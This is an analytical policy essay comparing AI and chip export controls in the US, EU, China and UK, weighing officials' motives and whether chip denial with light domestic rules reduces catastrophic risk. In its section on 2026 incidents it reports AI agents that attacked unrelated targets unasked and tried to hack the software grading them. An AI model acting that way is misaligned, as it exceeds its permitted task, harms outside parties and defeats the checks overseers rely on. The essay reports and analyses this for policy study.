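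China next considered controls on AI itself. In July 2026 its commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas transfers, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported that the proposals covered models, training data and chip designs.

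On October 16 the ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. None of the 23 entries appears to depend on the number of operations used in training.

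The draft would leave a gap much like the remote-access gap in American chip policy before November 2026. A foreign company could use a restricted Chinese model over the internet but could not run its own copy. The gap is probably deliberate, because it lets Chinese developers keep earning money from foreign customers while the model stays on computers they control.

The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch network of researchers on China, traces Chinese export controls to treaties on weapons of mass destruction but argues that China has since refined them to pursue broader strategic interests, including leverage over critical technologies. China's actions over the past two years fit that explanation better than misuse prevention alone, because China suspended the rare-earth controls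 when it got a trade truce.

### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* quotes the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute tests advanced models, often before release, but only when developers agree. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not given it access before release, despite promises at a summit the previous autumn. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

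The Labour Party went further in its 2024 election manifesto, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said in February 2024 that a Labour government would legally require companies to share test results. The new government repeated the general aim in the King's Speech of July 2024, the annual list of planned laws, but never published a bill.

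By May 2026 the AI bill was no longer on the government's list of planned legislation, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The government instead proposed a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products while officials temporarily relaxed existing rules, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains. In February 2025 the Guardian had reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

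British law is much firmer on exports than on domestic AI oversight. Since April 2024 exporters have needed a licence for quantum computers, certain microscopes used to inspect chips, and the technology for making *gate-all-around* transistors, the design used in the newest chips. Deliberately evading export controls can bring up to ten years in prison, while a developer that refuses to let the institute test its model faces no penalty. Earlier controls can matter too, because the chip designer Arm is based in Cambridge. The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm would not sell its most powerful server designs to Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse licences.

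### Four ways of dividing the controls

| | Legal force at home | Training-compute threshold at home | Legal force outward | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary federal testing; binding law in California and, from January 2027, New York | 10^26, in state law only | Binding chip licences with worldwide reach | Innovation and leadership at home; national security abroad |
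| European Union | Binding duties, fines and a power to recall models | 10^25 | Binding licences from national governments, chiefly Dutch ones for chipmaking machines | Large-scale harm at home; military use and strategic dependence abroad |
| China | Binding assessment and registration before public launch; wider law planned | None | Binding controls on rare earths, some of them suspended in 2025; AI controls in draft | Political and social stability at home; security and misuse abroad |
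| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | None | Binding licences for some chip and quantum technology | Avoiding surprise from new models at home; national security abroad |

The United States, the EU, China and the United Kingdom all have outward controls, and each restricts something that others find hard to replace. The differences between their lists therefore partly reflect what their companies make. The EU has few AI chips to sell, so leaving them unrestricted does not show restraint. Britain's shorter list is weak evidence of how willing its government would be to deny China a product as valuable as Nvidia's chips.

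Their domestic rules differ much more, and where the developers are based may explain much of the difference. When EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, no European company was known to have trained a model with 10^25 operations, the Act's threshold, so the threshold mainly burdened American companies. France and Germany had the most to lose, as home to the AI companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and that November they joined Italy in asking for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been based in Europe, the three countries might well have prevailed.

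China complicates this explanation because it has many advanced developers and regulates them anyway. But its binding rules focus on the content models generate for the public and do little to slow training. A government can evidently regulate its own AI companies strictly where it cares about the result and still leave them free to build more capable models.

The four cases also influence one another, so comparing them is less informative than it looks. The Dutch tightened their controls under American pressure, British ministers reportedly took Washington into account when they delayed their bill, and China announced some of its controls during a trade dispute with the United States. Treating Britain's voluntary system as independent support for the American one would therefore be a mistake.

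The comparison counts against the claim that binding domestic rules would make a country fall behind in the AI race. China has such rules, and American developers have kept selling in Europe under the AI Act. American developers that offer a model trained with more than 10^25 operations in Europe already have to prepare the kind of notice that the US government stopped requiring in January 2025, so restoring the federal duty would add little work. American officials cannot count on reading the European notices, because the Act requires the Commission to keep them confidential.

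## Which rationale best explains the record

The EU and China bind their own AI developers by law, so the light federal rules in the United States need explaining. Officials may have wanted to stay ahead of China, prevent a catastrophe or protect American companies' business. They may simply have used the legal powers closest to hand, or treated chips as something to trade for Chinese concessions. Each explanation fits at least part of the pattern, so the informative cases are those where they would have led to different decisions.

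### Why the asymmetry cannot reveal motive

A Commerce Department official who cared only about catastrophic risk, and not about beating China, would still restrict chips abroad, demand reports at home and wait for Congress to do more, given the legal powers available. An outsider would see the same asymmetry if she cared only about beating China.

Some invented numbers make the point more exactly. Suppose an official with those powers would produce this asymmetry 95 percent of the time if she were motivated by rivalry, and 90 percent of the time if she were motivated by safety. Someone who started out thinking the two motives equally likely would update like this:

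odds of rivalry = 1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 1.06, or about 51 percent

The observer has learned almost nothing from the asymmetry. Now suppose the official cancels a reporting duty that the law lets her keep. If rivalry would lead her to do that 40 percent of the time and safety only 5 percent, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the observer's estimate that rivalry is her motive rises from 50 to about 89 percent. Decisions are informative when officials had a real choice and their possible motives would have favored different options.

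Official wording can serve a legal purpose too. In its January 2026 rule on H200 sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". That sentence exempted the rule from a 2025 executive order requiring agencies to find ten regulations to repeal for each new one, so the bureau had a reason to write it whether or not it was true.

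### The explanations at their strongest

The case for rivalry rests on what officials said before the first chip controls. Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* that the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". He also argued that the 2022 restrictions on Russia showed that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and eventually weaken their armies.

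The domestic half of Sullivan's strategy was funding, including $52 billion for the chip industry. Tarun Chhabra, another Biden official, put investment first when he explained the strategy at an event (Brookings, 2022). Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, wrote in October 2022 that Washington was strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". If rivalry drove policy, officials would deny chips to China, help American developers, and want an early look at any model with military uses.

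The best evidence for a safety motive in an export rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the formal text of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS warned there that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons cheaply. It also quoted a presidential memorandum's warning that harm from AI "could occur even without malicious intent" if systems lacked protections. An official who believed this would try to limit the number of places where anyone could train such a model, and would also use every available power to learn about training in the United States, because accidents can happen there too.

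People with safety concerns influenced the Biden administration. Politico reported in December 2023 that the research organisation RAND had helped shape the reporting requirements in that year's executive order. RAND had received more than $15 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks from AI. This is better evidence about the reporting requirements than about the chip bans, which began a year earlier.

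The commercial explanation has a long academic history. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture and found that most of them worried about companies' power to set the policy agenda. This explanation predicts rules that suit American companies, but chip designers such as Nvidia and AI developers such as OpenAI want different things, so after nearly any decision an analyst can find a company that benefited.

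The least dramatic explanation is that the law makes it easier for the executive branch to act abroad than at home. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, found in 1966 that presidents got their way with Congress about 70 percent of the time on defence and foreign policy but only 40 percent on domestic matters. Later researchers found a smaller gap. Harold Koh, a law professor, argued in 1988 that presidents usually win in foreign affairs because they act first, Congress goes along and courts stay out. The chip controls followed that pattern. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security skipped the slower procedure for emerging technologies, citing an "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". If this explanation is right, officials would use whatever powers they have, abroad and at home, and would have no reason to give up a useful one.

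Finally, officials may restrict chips partly so that they can offer to loosen the controls in negotiations. In August 2023, after Chinese officials asked for looser controls, President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, rejected that approach, telling reporters that "we don't negotiate on matters of national security". Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in trade talks. Daniel Drezner's 1999 book *The Sanctions Paradox* gives a reason to expect poor results from such bargaining. Governments prefer to use economic pressure against adversaries, but adversaries are reluctant to make concessions that may weaken them in the next dispute. If bargaining drove policy, controls would tighten before talks and loosen in return for concessions, but this would explain little about domestic oversight.

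### Adopting and dropping the reporting duty

The 2023 duty to report large training runs suggests that safety mattered to at least some Biden officials, because its questions about self-copying and biological weapons would do little to keep the United States ahead of China. The government only asked questions, rather than imposing limits, because that was legally easier.

The stated purpose of the 2024 reporting proposal is more ambiguous. The Commerce Department's announcement, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, said the rule would "bolster our national defense". Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* describes the proposal as recognizing "significant safety and national security risks" and trying to counteract dangerous capabilities. The proposal supports both readings, so its text does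 little to settle the motives behind it.

It is more revealing that BIS, in its last months under Biden, issued the Diffusion Rule but left the much shorter and simpler quarterly reporting rule unfinished. The next administration could undo either one, so the risk of reversal does not explain the choice. Outward controls seem to have had higher priority, although the reporting survey had already given officials some information and may have made the quarterly rule seem less urgent.

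President Trump's decision to end the reporting duty is very hard to reconcile with a safety motive, and legal ease does not explain it. Rivalry explains it only if officials feared that reports would lead to licensing, which could slow American developers.

The commercial rationale fits the record better. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access to Advanced AI Models* reports that technology groups had threatened to challenge Biden's order.

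Party politics probably mattered as well. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Any president might cancel a predecessor's AI order for political reasons without considering chips, catastrophic risks or company profits.

### H200 sales and the payment

The decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China conflicts with Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, but Trump described it as a way to "keep America's lead in AI" in a post quoted by ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. His description is consistent with the decision if he meant a smaller lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions on sales should ensure that the buyer country's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".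 That standard is close to the sliding scale Sullivan rejected in 2022, since the H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips and two behind Vera Rubin.

The looser standard has a reasonable strategic argument behind it, since American sales take money and customers from Huawei. But rivalry can then justify both banning a chip and selling it, so this decision doesn't test whether rivalry explains the policy.

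The 25 percent payment on H200 sales helps to distinguish security motives from commercial ones. National security gives no reason to charge for a chip that is safe to sell, and charging for a dangerous one makes it hardly any safer, except by discouraging a few buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) noted that Nvidia might regain billions of dollars in lost business. The motive looks commercial, but the approval served Nvidia's interest at the expense of other companies, since American AI developers gained nothing from better chips going to their Chinese competitors.

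Nvidia also gained less than expected. It reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call. This low share is better evidence of Beijing's import policy than of Trump's motives, because he could not have known in December 2025 how few chips China would let in.

Safety concerns explain almost none of this decision, because none of the licence conditions covers the safety of the models that buyers train. Legal convenience explains only why the government collected the money as a tariff.

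Bargaining explains part of the record. Trump told President Xi himself about the decision to allow Nvidia chip sales to China and reported a positive response, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China and threatens Mexico* (2025). Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) said the move looked like a big concession, but noted that Chinese regulators were already discussing limits on purchases. Trump's announcement did not name anything China would give in return. The truce of November 2025 is a clearer example of an exchange, because the United States suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies and China suspended its rare-earth controls.

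Senator Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". The accusation is well supported for the H20 and the affiliates rule. For the H200, nobody outside the talks can tell whether Trump was seeking goodwill from Xi, helping Nvidia, or both.

### The exclusion of American-owned companies

The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, chiefly in Southeast Asia, but excludes shipments to companies headquartered in the United States. This exclusion is an unusually good test of the safety and legal explanations. A defender can say that officials lacked the power to do more about a training run in Texas. But chips sent to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia are exports, so BIS could have required a licence with any safety conditions it chose, yet it asked only for a report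 on the shipment.

An official worried about catastrophes would have seen licensing as a rare chance to act without waiting for Congress. Licence conditions could have required American companies to report large training runs at their foreign sites or protect their model weights to a set standard. None of the conditions BIS has chosen for American-owned sites requires either.

The exclusion fits rivalry very well. In a passage Johnson quotes, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it wanted to undermine the ability of companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. American ownership also reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk that someone will send the chips on to China. BIS has sorted companies by ownership from the start. In 2022 it applied a presumption of denial to chipmaking equipment for Chinese-owned factories in China, but reviewed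 applications case by case for factories there owned by American or allied companies.

A commercial rationale also fits the record, at least for the American cloud companies. They can import chips without a licence, while their Malaysian and Singaporean competitors now need one for the same chips. But the rule deprives Nvidia of potential customers, so a government acting for the chip industry is unlikely to have written it. Morrison Foerster places the rule within "a larger geopolitical effort" to keep computing power from Chinese companies, which seems right. The firm also mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress. After the Megaspeed scandal and the midterm elections, the administration had a political reason to act, whatever it thought about China.

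Bargaining does little to explain the rule, which tightened controls during a trade truce and drew a threat of countermeasures from Beijing. That was an odd time to act unless officials wanted something new to bargain with, and there is no sign that they did.

### Testing for hacking, by agreement

The testing order of June 2026 responded to a real danger. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about it, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks later*. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the order "an immense shift" from an administration that had previously rejected AI safety as a concern. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly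 discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

Trump said he postponed the May signing because the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". This was an unscripted remark about a decision he had just made, so it is probably better evidence of his thinking than the preamble of a rule. Sullivan had cited the lead as a reason to restrict China, while Trump cited it as a reason not to restrict American companies. Someone who cares mainly about the lead could easily hold both views.

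NOTUS reports that David Sacks had raised concerns about the effect on industry. After the final order cut the review period, the White House announced that it was not overseeing all new models, because such "government overreach" would chill speech and innovation. Commercial interests and the wish to stay ahead could both explain these changes, and the two can't be separated here because officials with either motive would have weakened the order in much the same way.

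The focus on hacking makes sense if the programme's main concern is the state's own security, because hacking threatens banks, military networks and power stations and is also useful to American intelligence agencies. Putting the National Security Agency in charge fits the same concern. A programme designed to prevent catastrophes of any kind would have covered pathogens and included open models.

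Legal limits explain why the order did not create compulsory approval, but not why it failed to restore compulsory reports.

The export-control letter that made Anthropic withdraw two models for 18 days in June is evidence against the view that the administration always protected American companies. It damaged a leading American developer and did nothing to preserve the country's lead in the short run. Fear that foreigners would use the models for hacking is enough to explain the letter, but may not be the only reason for it. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Ten days before the letter, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials might "weaponize" the testing order against companies they were clashing with, and gave Anthropic as his example. Commerce used export controls instead of that order, and no public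 evidence shows that the dispute caused the decision.

### Comparing the explanations

The table uses "partly" where an explanation accounts for some features of a decision but leaves an important one unexplained.

| Decision | Rivalry with China | Preventing catastrophe | Commercial interest | Legal ease | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting adopted, 2023 | Partly | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | No prediction |
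| Reporting dropped, 2025 | Partly | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | No prediction |
| H200 sales with a payment | Conflicts with the largest possible lead; fits a smaller one | Conflicts | Fits Nvidia's interest, conflicts with AI developers' | Explains only the tariff | Partly |
| American-owned companies excluded, November 2026 | Fits | Conflicts | Fits cloud companies' interest, conflicts with Nvidia's | Conflicts | No prediction |
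| Voluntary tests for hacking, 2026 | Fits | Partly | Fits | Partly | No prediction |

Commercial interest appears to explain the record best, but only if the beneficiary can change from row to row, because no single company's interests fit the whole column. Rivalry better explains whom the government restricts in general, but it does not explain the H200 payment or the end of reporting without commercial interest. Safety fits the Biden reporting duty and part of the response to Mythos. Legal ease explains the limits of what officials could do at home before 2025, but not why they later did less than the law allowed.

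These judgements cover only five decisions, and a different selection would change the picture somewhat. Rivalry would also explain the rule against selling Blackwell chips to China, for instance. The gap that let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips for about a year is harder to explain. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* traces it to the announcement that BIS would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. No commercial or military strategy explains why anyone would want to let Chinese companies buy a better chip in Malaysia than at home. Careless drafting is the most plausible cause, and some other puzzles in the record may have similarly mundane causes.

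### Different officials with different reasons

So far this comparison has treated the government as a single decision-maker. *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison's 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, is the classic critique of that assumption. Allison showed that a government's action can result from agency routines and from bargaining among officials, none of whom wanted exactly that outcome.

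The Biden administration had at least two aims. Sullivan wanted a large lead over China, while the drafters of the reporting duty also wanted to know whether American models were dangerous. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, held both. He wanted to know that AI systems were safe before release, and he told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that leading in AI was fundamental to national security. Treating either aim as a cover for the other would be a mistake.

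The Trump administration is more divided. Sacks tried to keep domestic rules light, and Commerce hurried to approve H200 licences. Then Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a tougher export rule for Commerce to issue. Chinese researchers have seen a plan in these actions. Fudan University (2026) described a "dual-track approach" in which Washington reviews access to advanced chips more strictly while selling packages of American technology to the rest of the world. This describes well what several officials wanted, but one of the tracks relied on a draft licensing rule that Commerce had withdrawn earlier that month, so the plan was less settled than the description suggested.

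Congress has been more consistent about China than either administration, but its members also care about sales. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce to withdraw the Diffusion Rule because of its "burdensome constraints on US companies", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. They feared that other countries would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes. Six months later the Senate passed a defence bill that put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. These positions are compatible because a senator can support both denying chips to China and selling them freely to other countries, such as Poland.

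The industry has not persuaded Congress that light oversight and foreign sales always go together. In September 2026, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google urged congressional leaders to keep chip tracking out of the defence bill, Roll Call reports. The tracking provision stayed in the bill despite the association's argument that even the impression of more government control over American technology would harm sales abroad.

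Bargaining may explain these bills better than the rules they would replace. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China that include technology executives. Members who trusted Trump to keep Blackwell chips out of those talks would have little reason to write an 18-month ban into law.

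## Whether denying rivals chips while regulating lightly at home can reduce catastrophic risk

Denying chips to China while regulating lightly at home could make a catastrophe less likely, even if officials mainly wanted to stay ahead of China or help American companies. Chip denial reduces some dangers regardless of domestic rules, since a developer with fewer chips can train and run fewer powerful models. The larger claim is that denial gives American developers time to be careful. This benefit depends on how they use the time, so it makes sense to judge chip denial and light domestic rules together.

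### The argument from lead time

The case for the combination has four steps:

1. Denying chips to China lengthens the American lead in AI.
2. A longer lead gives American developers time to make their systems safe before a rival catches up.
3. With fewer developers at the frontier, it is easier to get all of them to take precautions.
4. Heavy domestic rules would use up the lead, so the government should keep them light.

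Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for most of this, though not all at once. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get that many chips, it and the United States would both have such systems, and China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. This argument is about power, and in it he does not mention using the lead for safety work.

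Amodei added that part a few days later, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind. He said a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding back its rival, but speeding up leaves less time for care. Export controls seemed to him the best way to get both a lead and some caution, though he admitted the attempt might be futile.

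His version of the third step relied on regulation. He argued that American companies were easier to coordinate than two hostile governments because "they can all be brought under the same law". He accepted the premise of the fourth step, calling it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States merely slowed down. But he wanted chip denial to let the United States take precautions at home without China jumping ahead, not to replace those precautions.

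Others use the same premise to oppose domestic limits. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Leavy (2026) argued against it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. President Trump had reasoned similarly when he postponed his testing order in May.

### How much of a lead chip controls add

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 2026 estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

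Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures are compatible with a lead of several months, because a small difference in test scores can take a long time to close. For example, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 were four months behind the best closed ones, although the difference on its capability index was 8 points, only about 5 percent of a leading model's score.

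None of these estimates isolates the effect of chip controls, which had many loopholes for most of the period. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests the gap could reach nine months, but cites both the export controls and a crackdown on *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

The 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections that give a better idea of what the controls could do. They are estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. The post's rule of thumb is that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years.

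That seems generous. The compute used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year, and in January 2025 Amodei guessed that better methods were making each operation about four times as productive every year. Together these give twentyfold progress a year, so that:

lead in years = log(compute advantage) ÷ log(20)

For a tenfold advantage this comes to 0.77 years, or about nine months, which is much closer to the gap Epoch AI has measured.

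| Assumption about 2026 | American advantage in compute added | Lead by the blog's rule | Lead at twentyfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 to 1 | 18–36 months | 14 months |
| Smuggling continues at its earlier rate | 10 to 1 | 12–24 months | 9 months |
| Washington allows large chip sales | 1.7 to 1 | 3–6 months | 2 months |

On the more cautious figures, ending smuggling would add about five months to the lead, and allowing large sales would shorten it by about seven. Both calculations are rough. They assume that the two countries use the same methods and put the same share of their chips into training, and they treat compute added in one year as each country's whole supply.

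Anthropic was more optimistic in a May 2026 projection, writing that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both evasion of chip controls and distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from such a policy. Part of the gain would come from stopping distillation, which chip controls do not prevent.

The first step has critics too. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress, because engineers with few chips learn to use them more efficiently. Astral Codex Ten replies that researchers in both countries already look for every efficiency they can find, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones. Amodei likewise calculated that DeepSeek's low training costs were roughly in line with the industry's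 normal trend.

The reply is fairly convincing for the next few years, but over a longer period the controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. Chip denial is much less attractive if the greatest danger comes in the 2040s.

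### Why a longer lead may not buy safety work

Suppose denying rivals chips lengthens the American lead from six months to twelve. A leading developer that spends half its lead on safety would then spend six months on it instead of three, but one that spends none of its lead on safety would add no safety time.

A developer might not use any of the country's lead over China to pause, because its closest competitor is American. If that competitor is two months behind, a leader that pauses for six months ends up four months behind it, however far behind the Chinese companies are. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A single company therefore can't use much of the country's lead without losing its own position.

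Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for another team to win safely as to win safely itself, and at 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

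When every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team chooses

safety = lead over the runner-up ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions. The leader can then afford only as much safety as its lead will cover.

If an American company is 0.1 ahead of another American company and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one, with an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1. That leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. Denying chips to the Chinese company might leave it 0.7 behind the leader, but the leader still chooses 0.1 because the other American company is as close as before.

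The original model does not include a law that stops American companies from undercutting each other on safety. If such a law is added, the Chinese company becomes the competitor that matters, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, or to 0.7 if the government also denies China chips.

| | Without chip denial | With chip denial |
|---|---|---|
| American companies free to undercut each other | 0.1 | 0.1 |
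| Law prevents them from doing so | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that chip denial and domestic rules can be complements. In this example, denial achieves nothing on its own but makes the law more effective.

The model partly supports the third step of the argument, because extra teams can increase the danger. But removing a distant competitor does little to reduce it when several close ones remain. In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build frontier models, and only one Chinese company.

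Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Reporting rules need not add to this danger, since a government can keep the reports confidential.

The model cannot forecast how real companies will behave. It treats safety purely as a disadvantage, although a developer whose AI systems cheat on their tasks has a commercial reason to fix them. It also assumes one decision and one winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from accidents.

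### What American developers did in 2026

The best-known failure so far, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, involved an American developer's models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents that, without being asked, attacked targets unrelated to their task. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies, including his own, had milder incidents.

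Chip controls on China could not have prevented these incidents. Companies with the most capable models will usually encounter new kinds of failure first, so the incidents do not show that American developers are less careful than Chinese ones. But this also means that a policy that keeps the United States ahead makes the first serious accident more likely to happen there.

Denial may even make such an accident happen sooner. An American developer that gets the chips Nvidia cannot sell to China can train a more capable model sooner. If that developer does not use the extra time or compute for safety, the combination of chip denial and light regulation could increase the risk from American models while reducing the risk from Chinese ones.

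#### Anthropic's six-week delay

The clearest example of a developer voluntarily slowing its own work came in November 2026, when Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

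The delay will probably have much less effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and found that these capabilities would arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research, which produces much of the progress, continues in the meantime.

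Anthropic is also trying a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require before a new model can help build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model to test a waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. They explain that even a long wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

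| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for AI that fully automates AI research; 3.5–5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

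All these figures are uncertain and come from a single family of models, but they are far from the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

In 2025 he had imagined spending a quarter of a two-year lead, or six months, on safety. Anthropic's six-week delay nearly meets that standard in calendar time, at about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but measured by its modelled effect, it used about 1 percent of the lead.

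That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. Six weeks of security work could stop someone from stealing the model, even if it delays the next generation by only a few days. Amodei says outside evaluators have begun working inside the company, and they may be able to judge how it used the time. A commenter in StanislavKrym's thread suspected that Anthropic had reached a natural break between training runs. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Without a reporting duty, the public has to rely on the company, its evaluators or a whistleblower to find out whether a pause is real.

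### How much of the lead domestic rules would use

The cost of regulation depends heavily on the rule. Astral Codex Ten estimates that laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act add about 1 percent to the cost of training, and that outside audits and chip tracking might add another 1 percent. Together, these would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold and, by the twentyfold formula, shorten the lead by two or three days.

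The estimate rests partly on a guess that safety testing would cost $25 million and a future training run $25 billion to $75 billion. Current runs can be much cheaper. At $2.50 per H100 per hour and 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $174 million, and $25 million is 14 percent of that. Even if a developer had to take the full $25 million out of its training budget, it would lose only 19 days under the formula. The developer could also spread the cost over several models and over a research budget much larger than the cost of one run.

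Reporting and testing therefore use up little of the lead, unless officials take months to respond. But a binding waiting period of 60 to 90 days could use up most of a seven-month lead if it delayed American developers by two to five months and did not affect Chinese ones.

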